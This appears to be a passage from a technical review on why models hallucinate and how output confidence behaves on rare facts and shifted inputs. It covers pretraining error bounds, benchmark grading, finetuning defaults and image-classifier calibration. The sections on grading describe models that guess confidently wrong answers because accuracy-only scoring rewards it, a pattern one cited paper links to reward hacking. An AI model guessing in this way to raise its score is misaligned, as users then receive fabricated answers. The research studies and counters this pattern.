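The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of real text above it.

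The proof treats wrongly accepted errors and wrongly rejected valid texts separately. An error that the model wrongly accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as often. If the model wrongly rejects valid texts that make up a share r of real text, those texts make up r/2 of the test. If the model is also calibrated, a share r of its own output lies below the threshold. At most |V| valid texts can be in that share, each with a probability of 1/|E| or less, so they account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, and errors must make up the rest of r.

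Kalai and colleagues also explain why δ should be small after pretraining. One way to adjust a model is to multiply all the probabilities above the threshold by a common factor, then rescale so that the total is still 1. As the factor moves away from 1, the loss initially changes at a rate of magnitude δ. If δ were large, this simple adjustment would lower the loss, and training would normally have made it already.

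### The bound for facts seen once

For arbitrary facts, each prompt has one correct answer, picked at random and independently of the others, so knowing a thousand birthdays does not help with the next. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of prompts that appear exactly once with a real answer, divided by the number of training examples N. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

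where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any prompt has. For birthdays it is 364. Prompts in training and in use come from the same distribution, so the bound involves no distribution shift.

The example that Kalai and colleagues give in the published version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The correction terms make the guaranteed figure somewhat lower, and for small N they cancel it entirely. With δ set to zero:

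| Training examples N | Size of the (35 + 6 ln N)/√N term | Guaranteed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 0.90 | none |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 18.0% |
| 1 billion | 0.005 | 18.9% |

A matching result shows that the bound is nearly as high as it could be. Some calibrated model has an error rate of at most sr − sr/(|E| + 1) + 13/√N, where |E| is the largest number of wrong answers. For N = 100 million examples, this limit is 20.1%.

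With no information about a person's birthday, a model minimizes its expected loss by giving each of the 365 dates the same probability, an entropy of 5.90 nats. Missing data therefore flatten the output of a calibrated model. This is the best theoretical support for the common account of errors, but it supports only the first half of that account.

The answer is wrong because the model never learned the birthday, not because the probabilities are flat. No method of selecting a date can recover the missing fact. Sampling from the 365 dates gives the wrong answer 364 times in 365, and so does always picking the most probable date. A model that put 0.99 on a single arbitrary date would get just as many birthdays wrong, although it would be so badly miscalibrated that the bound would guarantee little.

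### Errors on well-documented facts

The bound is zero for facts that appear many times, such as the capitals of countries, which models rarely get wrong. Book and article references should also have a low singleton rate, since authors and publishers list them repeatedly, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 after submitting made-up cases, and suggest that limited capacity may be to blame for invented references, because a network has to fit the titles into the same parameters as everything else it has learned.

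Some models can't represent the distinction they need, however much data they have. Kalai and colleagues use the example of a trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from only the previous two. The model must complete both "She lost it and was completely out of…" and "He lost it and was completely out of…". Both prompts end in "out of", so the probability of "her mind" is the same after each, as is the probability of "his mind", and the model is wrong at least half the time on average. Its output may be flat even though both sentences are common.

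Measurements of real models show that accuracy rises with frequency. According to *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), Kandpal and colleagues found in 2023 that accuracy on questions correlated strongly with the number of training documents that mention the subject. Results that year on PopQA, a set of questions graded by the popularity of their subjects, supported the same conclusion. *Predictable Confabulations* itself found that, across four families of models, recall follows an S-shaped curve in a weighted sum of the logarithms of topic frequency and model size. A larger model can therefore partly make up for a rarer topic.

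In *NanoKnow* (2026), a small model with public training text was more than twice as accurate on questions with answers in 51 or more training documents as on questions with answers in 1 to 5. Accuracy also tended to rise with frequency when the model could read a passage containing the answer, which suggests that part of the difference comes from common answers being easier. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the frequency of a person or thing from the frequency of the name used in the question. Both correlated with accuracy in the open model Pythia-12B, but the frequency of the person or thing mattered more.

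A rare fact may also be in the network but hard to retrieve. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compares the least popular fifth of facts with the most popular fifth. In frontier models, the share of facts encoded differed by only about five percentage points between the two groups, but the share of encoded facts that the models could recall without first reasoning differed far more. Missing mass can't explain a failure on a fact that the model has stored, though it still fits small models such as Gemma3-4B, which had much larger gaps in encoding. All these studies measured accuracy, so they don't show whether the wrong answers came from flat or peaked distributions.

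### Testing and questioning the assumptions

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the original bound by varying the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. As predicted, hallucination rose with that share and fell as miscalibration increased, but the effect sizes varied so much between models and datasets that they treat the relationship as qualitative. They also reduced hallucination by deliberately miscalibrating a model so that it concentrated its probability on facts it had learned well.

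Miscalibration does not always prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, found that hallucination depends on a simpler quantity than calibration. They call it innovation, the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. When the training data are all true, every falsehood is a new statement, so a model that hallucinates must innovate. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions that facts are sparse and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, they prove that a model that innovates will, with high probability, also hallucinate. This holds even if the model is miscalibrated, and more training data alone won't prevent it.

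The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that all unseen statements are equally plausible. This is reasonable for birthdays but not for chemical formulas, since a chemist can tell a promising one from a random one. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, show that under the original assumptions, a model has almost no chance of saying anything both new and true. They add a "frontier" of unseen statements, each with a chance of being true between α and β. For output from this frontier, the ratio of expected discoveries to expected falsehoods is between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If every such statement has a one-in-ten chance of being true, the model produces, on average, nine falsehoods for each discovery.

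They then trained models to propose chemical formulas with specified properties and changes to DNA sequences that would produce a desired pattern of gene regulation. The test answers postdated the models' training data. Models whose training sets contained more facts that appeared only once consistently made more correct discoveries, although the effect weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated. Assigning probability to unseen statements can therefore be useful when the training data contain patterns that extend to new cases.

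### What changes when a model can say "I don't know"

The 2023 bound doesn't cover questions or abstention. The later version counts "I don't know" as a valid reply and allows any number of such replies in the training data. Adding them doesn't by itself remove the errors, because a calibrated model produces "I don't know" as often as the writers of its training text did, and that rate may not match the gaps in what it has learned.

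Avoiding the errors means giving up calibration. Suppose the training data cover 80% of the birthdays that users ask about, and real text always answers with a date. A model that gives the right date for those birthdays and says "I don't know" for the other 20% makes no errors. All of its output lies above the threshold, but only 80% of real text does, so δ is 0.2 and the bound falls to zero.

Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. They point out that a system would never hallucinate if it used only a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else. Developers can also finetune a model to abstain.

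### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues attribute chatbots' tendency to guess, even when they could abstain, to the way developers grade them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday therefore scores 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining scores zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine used right-or-wrong grading, and only WildBench could give any credit for expressing uncertainty.

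Kalai and colleagues report that OpenAI's o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, but more than three quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with a probability c of being right then has an expected score of

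c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if c is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a mistake costs 3 points. Someone who is 60% sure can expect −0.6 points from answering and would do better to abstain.

They tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple safeguard, which ran each question twice and withheld the answer if the two replies disagreed. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question included a rule that abstaining earned half a point, equivalent to a one-point penalty for errors, the safeguard raised the penalised score from 0.18 to 0.30. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never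 answering.

### Replies to the grading argument

The incentive to guess depends on the kind of question. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that even a blind guess has a fair chance of scoring on a multiple-choice test, but on an open question guessing helps only if the model has some idea of the answer. The paper also finds an incentive to guess in training, where reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems gives no reward to a reply without the correct number, even if the model declines to answer.

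According to *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes of hallucination but do not separate the two empirically. Their experiment with four models doesn't separate them either. It shows that scoring can change which system looks better, but they did not train a model under the new scoring to see whether it guessed less.

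Stating the threshold may also have little effect. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased it.

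The models' poor estimates of their own accuracy can't fully explain why they respond so little to the threshold. Moon also gave the models a candidate answer and the probability that it was right, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where following the rule strictly scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, they averaged 0.037. These models are much smaller than the four that Kalai and colleagues tested, which did abstain more at higher thresholds.

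## Experiments that shift the input step by step

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested trained networks on inputs that were more and more unlike the training data and found that predictions usually drifted towards a constant. These inputs fall between those covered by the ReLU theorem, which describes inputs at an unlimited distance from the training data, and the bound for rare facts, which involves no distribution shift. For most classifiers the constant is a fairly flat distribution, so these experiments are the strongest evidence that unfamiliar inputs flatten the output. Later work found a similar drift in a language model, but towards a default that could be flat or peaked, depending on the finetuning data.

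### The best prediction that ignores the input

The constant is the optimal constant solution (OCS), the single prediction with the lowest average loss on the training data. For N training examples with labels y₁ to y_N and a loss function L, it is

f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ).

The value of the OCS depends on the loss. Under cross-entropy, it is the label frequencies, for the same reason that a language model's loss is lowest when its probabilities match the true frequencies. Under squared error, it is the average label. Kang and colleagues also used a loss for networks that predict a number and a margin of error, such as a person's age give or take some years. With that loss, the OCS is the mean and spread of all the training labels.

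With ten equally common labels, the OCS gives each a probability of 0.1, and its entropy is 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten labels. With unbalanced labels, the OCS can be sharply peaked. If 99% of a fraud detector's training examples are legitimate payments, its OCS gives "legitimate" a probability of 0.99 and has an entropy of only 0.06 nats. A network that reverted to this OCS on strange payments would classify them as legitimate with 99% confidence.

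### Measuring the shift and the response

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of product reviews. Some shifts were artificial, such as noise in CIFAR-10 photographs or blur in portraits. Others came from differences in the source of the data. For example, networks trained on ImageNet photographs had to classify sketches and artistic renditions of the same kinds of object.

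Kang and colleagues put the shifts on one scale by training a simple second classifier to tell the training data from the test data. The OOD score is the average probability that this classifier gives to "test data" on test inputs. A score of 0.5 means it can't tell the two collections apart, and 1 means it always can. They point out that the score can mislead. If a training set contains cats of every colour and the test set contains only black ones, the classifier can easily tell the two apart, although the network has seen plenty of black cats.

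For classifiers, they measured the response as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each prediction and the OCS, averaged over the test inputs. With K equally common labels, this distance equals log K minus the entropy of the prediction, so a prediction moves closer to the OCS exactly when it flattens. For example, a ten-label prediction with 0.91 on one label and 0.01 on each of the others has an entropy of 0.50 nats and a distance of 1.80 nats. A flatter prediction, with 0.55 on one label and 0.05 on each of the others, has an entropy of 1.68 nats and a distance of 0.63 nats.

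As the OOD score rose, predictions moved closer to the OCS. The trend held for convolutional networks and transformers, and for all three losses. Kang and colleagues also increased one type of shift at a time, gradually rotating handwritten 6s further and adding more noise to photographs of automobiles. In both cases, the average prediction moved towards the label frequencies.

The average of several predictions can be flat even when none of them is. If a network puts all its probability on a different label for each of ten pictures, the average probability is 0.1 for each label. The distance measure avoids this problem because it compares each prediction with the OCS before averaging.

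The networks that predicted a margin of error provide evidence that outputs revert to the OCS, against the simpler explanation that they just shrink towards zero. The margin widened as the shift grew, as reversion to the OCS predicts, whereas shrinking outputs would have narrowed it. Results from a classifier with ten balanced labels fit both explanations, because the OCS and logits of zero both give each label a probability of 0.1.

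The evidence for text is more limited and comes from one set of Amazon reviews. To strengthen the shift, Kang and colleagues kept only test reviews that a classifier got wrong. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, even on familiar data, so this selection may explain some of the flattening.

### Why the bias terms take over

In the ReLU theorem, the part of the logits that depends on the input outgrows the constants and determines the prediction. Kang and colleagues found that this part shrank on rotated digits and noisy photographs, leaving the constants to determine the prediction.

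Each layer multiplies its features, the numbers it receives from the layer before, by a matrix of weights and adds constant bias terms. After training, a weight matrix responds strongly to a few directions and weakly to the rest. The features of training images lay mostly along the strong directions. As rotation or noise increased, a smaller share of the features' squared length lay along them, so multiplying by the weights gave a smaller result. The next layer then received smaller numbers, and the shrinkage grew towards the output.

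They also computed the network's output with the features at a late layer set to zero, so that only the bias terms remained. This output closely matched the OCS, both for a network trained with cross-entropy and for one trained with squared error. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) helps to explain the match. It found that bias terms drive networks towards the OCS early in training, when the networks learn the average output before the details.

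A small example shows how a weaker signal changes the prediction. Suppose cats, dogs and foxes make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the training pictures, and the bias terms alone reproduce these frequencies. A clear picture of a fox adds 6 to the logit for "fox", and a less familiar one adds only a fraction of that:

| Signal strength | Cat | Dog | Fox | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.990 | 0.06 |
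| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.08 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 |

Software that picks the most probable label is still correct at a strength of 0.25. At 0.1 it outputs "cat", the most common label in the training data. Flattening has led to an error even though the software picked the top-ranked candidate.

Kang and colleagues found the same shrinkage in a larger ImageNet network tested on sketches and renditions. They also found similar trends in networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither.

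In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue that reversion and the ReLU theorem are each correct in their own setting. In their account, a network without normalisation that predicts an unbounded number from a few inputs will diverge, while softmax, normalisation layers and high-dimensional inputs lead to a constant output. They trained 15 small networks on the curve x² and tested them outside the training interval. The outputs of 14 networks kept growing in both directions, while the output of the other returned to its bias on one side. Softmax is the least convincing of their three conditions, because the ReLU theorem also applies to softmax classifiers.

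Rocha and colleagues consider the constant more dangerous in one respect, because a plausible middling value arouses less suspicion than an absurd one.

### A theorem for a simplified network

Kang and colleagues support their explanation with a theorem about a network that sorts inputs into two classes, labelled −1 and +1, by the sign of a single output. It has L layers and no bias terms:

f(x) = W_L σ(W_{L−1} … σ(W₁x) …),

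where σ is the ReLU function. The inputs have a length of at most 1, so they can't move ever further out as they do in the ReLU theorem. Training uses gradient descent with infinitely small steps and continues until the network classifies every training example correctly by some margin.

Earlier work showed that this kind of training favours the smallest weights that achieve the margin. In a deep and wide network, each of the resulting weight matrices has a rank close to one, which means that it responds to little more than a single direction. Training inputs must produce features of at least a certain size, or the network could not reach its margin. For unfamiliar inputs, suppose that at some layer the features have an average component of at most ε along the one direction that counts. The average size of the output is then at most roughly

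C₀ (ε + C₂^(−1/L) √((L + 1)/L)),

where C₀ and C₂ are constants.

In this form, the bound is too weak for the argument. Its second term tends to 1 as the network gets deeper, so the bound stays near C₀ even if ε is zero. An earlier step of the proof contains a tighter expression that does tend to zero. The theorem also doesn't prove that unfamiliar features miss the important direction. Kang and colleagues hypothesise this on the grounds that training never optimises the network for such inputs, and they rely on their measurements for support.

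A separate result covers a model with one bias term added to its output. After training, this bias is proportional to the sum of the labels of the examples nearest the boundary between the classes. If six of ten such examples are labelled +1 and four −1, the bias is positive. The bias approximates the OCS only if these examples have about the same mix of labels as the whole training set.

### Shifts that make features grow

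Kang and colleagues report two cases in which predictions moved away from the OCS. In the first, they altered images of digits with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's loss. The altered images had a higher OOD score than the originals, but their predictions were further from the OCS and their features were larger throughout the network. This is probably because the method produces changes that the weights respond to strongly.

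In the other case, a network estimated age from photographs of faces. When Kang and colleagues blurred the faces, the network's features shrank and its predictions moved towards the OCS. When they added impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, the features grew and the predictions moved away from the OCS. The network also predicted higher ages as the noise increased. They suggest that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

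These cases suggest that the output depends not only on how unfamiliar an input is, but also on whether it contains something the network has learned to respond to. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object on similar grounds to using a classifier's uncertainty to detect out-of-distribution inputs. In their example, a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently mislabel an aeroplane because the picture contains a feature that distinguishes the two animals.

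Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', since nothing in training had required the network to tell them apart. A detector based on distances between features scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When features overlap like this, there is no reason to expect them to shrink or the output to flatten. Li and colleagues also note the opposite problem, that a familiar but ambiguous picture can make a classifier uncertain.

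Models that make predictions from tables of data provide some indirect support for flattening. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) built a detector on the assumption that such a model is confident about familiar rows and uncertain about shifted ones. The detector retrains part of the model to contradict its own predictions on new rows while staying accurate on familiar ones, which should be easier if the model was already uncertain about the new rows. Their theorem covers only extreme shifts, and its condition failed on all ten benchmarks where they estimated it. Even so, the two training goals conflicted less on shifted data in nine of the ten.

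### Abstaining on strange inputs

If the OCS corresponds to a cautious action, reversion can make a system cautious on inputs that nobody prepared it for. Kang and colleagues tested this with a task in which a program either labels a CIFAR-10 picture or abstains. A right label earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 4 and abstaining earns 0. With ten equally common labels, a blind guess has an expected score of

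0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5.

One network learned to predict the reward for each label and for abstaining, and the program chose the option with the highest predicted reward. Its OCS is −3.5 for every label and 0 for abstaining, so the program abstains if the predictions revert to the OCS. Partial reversion is enough, because a predicted reward that starts at 1 and moves in a straight line towards −3.5 drops below zero after 22% of the distance.

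The comparison was an ordinary classifier trained with cross-entropy. Every training picture has a true label, so "abstain" is never the correct answer and has a probability of zero in the OCS. This classifier still picks one of the ten labels, however flat its output becomes.

On CIFAR-10 and three other image datasets, the reward predictor abstained more often as the shift grew, while the classifier never abstained. The two earned similar rewards on images similar to the training data, but the reward predictor's advantage increased with the shift.

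Kang and colleagues also calculated the best achievable result by calibrating a classifier on the shifted pictures and having it abstain whenever its confidence was below 0.8, the break-even point for these rewards. The reward predictor's results were much closer to this best case than to the ordinary classifier's. A flattened output can therefore support abstention, although the ordinary classifier could not use it for that purpose.

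### Unfamiliar questions in a finetuned language model

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, looked for a similar default in Llama 2 7B, an open language model from Meta. Finetuning examples may ask for facts that the model did not learn in pretraining. The model may struggle to learn each answer, but it can reduce its loss by learning what kind of answer such questions usually get. The best blind guess is

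P_unf = argmin_P Σ L(P, sᵢ),

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar finetuning examples and sᵢ is the target answer or reward for each one. The formula is that of the OCS with the familiar examples left out.

They defined a question's unfamiliarity by how badly the pretrained model answered it. In MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, a question counted as unfamiliar if the model gave the right letter a probability below about 0.70. In TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, a question was unfamiliar if more than 6 of 12 sampled answers were wrong. This definition also counts a question about a well-documented fact as unfamiliar if the model answers it badly, so the experiments measure a lack of knowledge more directly than distance from the training data.

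Kang and colleagues finetuned the model on MMLU in two ways. In the first run, the target answers were spread evenly across the letters A to D. In the second, only the familiar questions had evenly spread targets, while the targets for unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 0.25 for each letter, while the second's approached 0.5 for B and 0.5 for C, even on questions whose right answer was A or D.

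Three runs on TriviaQA used different answers for the unfamiliar questions:

- With the true answer as the target for every question, the model gave more and more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" as the target for unfamiliar questions only, it said "I don't know" more and more often.
- With the same number of "I don't know" targets, but no link to unfamiliarity, it gave a mixture of answers and "I don't know" that did not vary with how familiar the question was.

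The last two runs contained equal numbers of "I don't know" replies, so the difference between them came from which questions had that reply. The default also need not be flat:

| Targets of unfamiliar examples | Best blind guess | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D equally often | 0.25 for each letter | 1.39 |
| B and C equally often | 0.5 for B, 0.5 for C | 0.69 |
| Always "I don't know" | 1 for "I don't know" | 0 |

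In reinforcement learning, the default depends on the rewards. Kang and colleagues gave the model 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. Abstaining earned −3 in one version and 0 in the other. A blind guess among four letters has an expected score of

0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75,

so guessing is better than abstaining in the first version and worse in the second. On unfamiliar questions, the models learned to guess in the first version and to abstain in the second. The same happened on TriviaQA, although guessing is less useful there. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right has an expected score of −2.5, and one with no chance scores −3, the same as abstaining in the first version.

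These rewards don't require a flat distribution even when guessing is best. If each letter is right a quarter of the time, always answering A gets the same average reward, −1.75, as spreading the guesses evenly, but cross-entropy is lowest when the probabilities are even.

The same default appeared in reward models, which score answers to supply the rewards for reinforcement learning. They gave unfamiliar answers high scores if the unfamiliar answers in their training data were all correct, and low scores if those were all incorrect. Kang and colleagues used this to train a cautious reward model on the language model's own attempts, which are mostly wrong on unfamiliar subjects. When the language model wrote short biographies, 64% of its claims were true after training with the cautious reward model, compared with 53% with a standard reward model and 47% with ordinary finetuning. For plots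 of books and films, the figures were 80%, 54% and 45%.

The controlled changes to the finetuning data are strong evidence that those data determine the default. However, each model learned a single task, so it is less clear which default a chatbot would acquire from finetuning data that mix many tasks. Kang and colleagues also do not establish how models respond to partly familiar questions.

### Falling back on token frequencies

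For a pretrained language model, the OCS is the overall frequency of each token in the training text. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, compared these frequencies with the output of Pythia 410M, a small open model with public training text. The higher the entropy of the output, the closer it tended to be to the token frequencies. Such an output is flat in that no candidate stands out, but common words still have much more probability than rare ones.

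They traced part of this behaviour to individual neurons in the last layer. Some, which they call token frequency neurons, raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. One of them moved the output towards the token frequencies by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones, which suggests that the model tends to give common tokens more probability than their frequency warrants.

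Other neurons, called entropy neurons, act much like a temperature. They add length to the model's final vector in directions that hardly affect the logits, and layer normalisation then rescales the whole vector to a fixed length. If the part that affects the logits has a length of 3 and an entropy neuron adds 4 at right angles to it, the total length becomes 5, so after normalisation that part is three fifths as large as it would have been. With only two candidates, a gap of 6 between their logits shrinks to 3.6, and the leading candidate's probability falls from 0.998 to 0.973, but their ranking stays the same.

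In GPT-2 Small, one entropy neuron raised the loss slightly when the model was right but prevented very large losses when it was confidently wrong. Stolfo and colleagues also gave the model passages of 100 tokens, each followed by an exact copy. When they kept this neuron's activation from rising above its usual level during the copy, the output's entropy fell by up to 70%. These experiments on small, older models show how a language model can flatten its output probabilities, but they did not test whether unfamiliar prompts trigger this flattening.

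### Foreign images with high likelihood

Generative models of images can also assign a probability density to a whole image. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that these models can give unfamiliar images a high density. They trained a model called Glow on one collection of images and measured the density it gave to another. The unit is bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of pixel values, so lower figures mean a higher density.

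| Training images | New images of the same kind | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Clothing | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values, so the difference of 1.075 bits per value in the first row adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. With the datasets swapped, a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs the higher density.

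Two other kinds of model had the same problem. One was PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel value at a time, much as a language model predicts tokens. Its high likelihood for house numbers means that it tended to give more probability to the actual next pixel value in these unfamiliar images than in familiar ones.

A model can assign high density to images it rarely generates. In a bell curve with 3,072 dimensions, the centre is the densest point, but samples almost never fall near it because nearly all of the volume is further out. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the high density of out-of-distribution images to the mean and variance of their pixel values and to the curvature of the model's density.

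Later studies suggest that models assign higher likelihoods to simpler inputs. According to *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026), Serrà and colleagues identified an image's complexity, measured by how well it compresses, as the main influence on its likelihood. The paper found the same bias in rectified flow, a newer type of image generator. The bias also appears in recordings of brain activity, where *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports higher likelihoods for artificially smoothed signals than for familiar ones, and the highest for completely flat segments.

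Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, found that several kinds of network rank simple images above complex ones even within a single test set. For PixelCNN++, the density ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with a ranking by how well the images compress. An iGPT model trained on one complex image ranked the test images much like one trained on the full collection, with a correlation of about 0.95, so the preference doesn't depend on having many simple pictures in the training data. But the ranking from DINOv2, a network that learns image features, had almost no correlation with those of most other models, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the low resolution of the test images.

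They report a similar pattern in language models, which give high likelihoods to repetitive strings with little meaning. Repeated passages had a related effect in the GPT-2 Small experiment, where the model's entropy fell sharply on the second copy because the model could copy each next token from the first.

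## Calibration of image classifiers under distribution shift

When an image classifier receives blurred or noisy photographs, its output probabilities usually flatten, but its accuracy tends to fall faster than its confidence. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues measured this overconfidence across many kinds of image damage. Several newer networks are underconfident on familiar pictures, so moderate damage can bring their confidence closer to their accuracy. Classifiers suit these measurements because every picture has a known label and researchers can add damage in steps.

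### Eighty versions of the test pictures

Ovadia and colleagues trained ResNets, an older convolutional design, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They then tested the models on 80 altered versions of each test set, one for each of 16 types of distortion at each of five strengths.

The study compared the ordinary softmax output with several methods for improving it. Temperature scaling used one temperature, fitted to undistorted images. Dropout switched off random units during prediction and averaged the results of 128 runs. An ensemble averaged the probabilities of ten networks trained from different random weights. Accuracy and calibration both worsened with every method as the distortions grew stronger. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) over the distorted images.

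| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary output | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling more than halved the median ECE on CIFAR-10, but left large errors on the worst-affected versions. In a separate task, predicting clicks on advertisements, Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift by replacing some categories in the data with random ones. Temperature scaling made calibration worse there, raising the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113.

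Ensembles performed best under strong distortion. Five members gave most of the benefit, although larger ensembles, up to 50, still improved a little. Doubling the number of filters in a single network brought no such improvement, so the benefit doesn't come from size alone. An ensemble of five needs five times the computation and storage of one network.

Averaging the predictions of an ensemble lowers confidence where its members disagree. Suppose three networks classify pictures as cats or dogs, each with 90% confidence. If all three predict "cat" for one picture, the average probability of "cat" is 0.90. If one of them predicts "dog" for a second picture because it is blurred, the average is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.63. Temperature scaling applied to any one of these networks could not assign different confidence to the two pictures, because each network is equally confident about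 both.

### Confidence that falls too slowly

The drift towards label frequencies that Kang and colleagues observed helps to explain why confidence falls under shift, but it doesn't make confidence fall as fast as accuracy. Suppose a classifier with two labels has a gap of 3 between its logits on every familiar picture. Its confidence is 0.95, but it is right only 88% of the time. Temperature scaling finds a temperature of 1.5, which reduces the gap to 2 and the confidence to 0.88. Blur then halves the original gap to 1.5 and lowers accuracy to 60%:

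| Pictures | Accuracy | Confidence without scaling | Confidence at temperature 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Blurred | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.73 |

Temperature scaling has flattened the distribution and reduced overconfidence on blurred images from 0.22 to 0.13. Removing the overconfidence would take a temperature of 3.7, which nobody could have worked out from the familiar images.

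*Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) found that a classifier's average confidence is an unreliable estimate of its accuracy on shifted images, but that the drop in confidence from familiar to shifted images helps predict the drop in accuracy.

But the size of that drop depends on the kind of shift. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) compares damaged pictures with undamaged pictures of subtypes missing from training, such as dog breeds the classifier has never seen. The paper adjusts the strength of each kind of damage until it reduces accuracy as much as the new subtypes do. Damage then lowered confidence by 17.3 percentage points on average, and new subtypes lowered it by only 9.9. A rule fitted to blur and noise that estimates accuracy from confidence would therefore overestimate accuracy on new subtypes. A sharp photograph of an unfamiliar breed may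 contain plenty of features that the network responds to, whereas blur removes them.

### Confident answers about foreign images

Ovadia and colleagues tested a classifier of handwritten digits on pictures of letters. With most methods, it made high-confidence predictions, when ideally its output would have had high entropy. They also trained a classifier on DNA from ten classes of bacteria and tested it on a mixture that included 60 unfamiliar classes. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

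A small text classifier that sorted newsgroup posts by topic came closer to the ideal. With most methods, its predictions had the highest entropy on sentences from an unrelated source. Posts on unfamiliar topics were harder to detect, and only the ensembles consistently gave them higher entropy than posts on familiar topics.

### Newer networks that start underconfident

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 models from 16 families. Vision Transformers, which apply the transformer architecture to image patches, and MLP-Mixer, which also has no convolutions, were accurate and well calibrated on ImageNet. Corrupting the images increased their ECE, but more slowly than for the other families. Within a family, larger models tended to have a slightly higher ECE than smaller ones on in-distribution images, but a lower ECE under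 strong shift.

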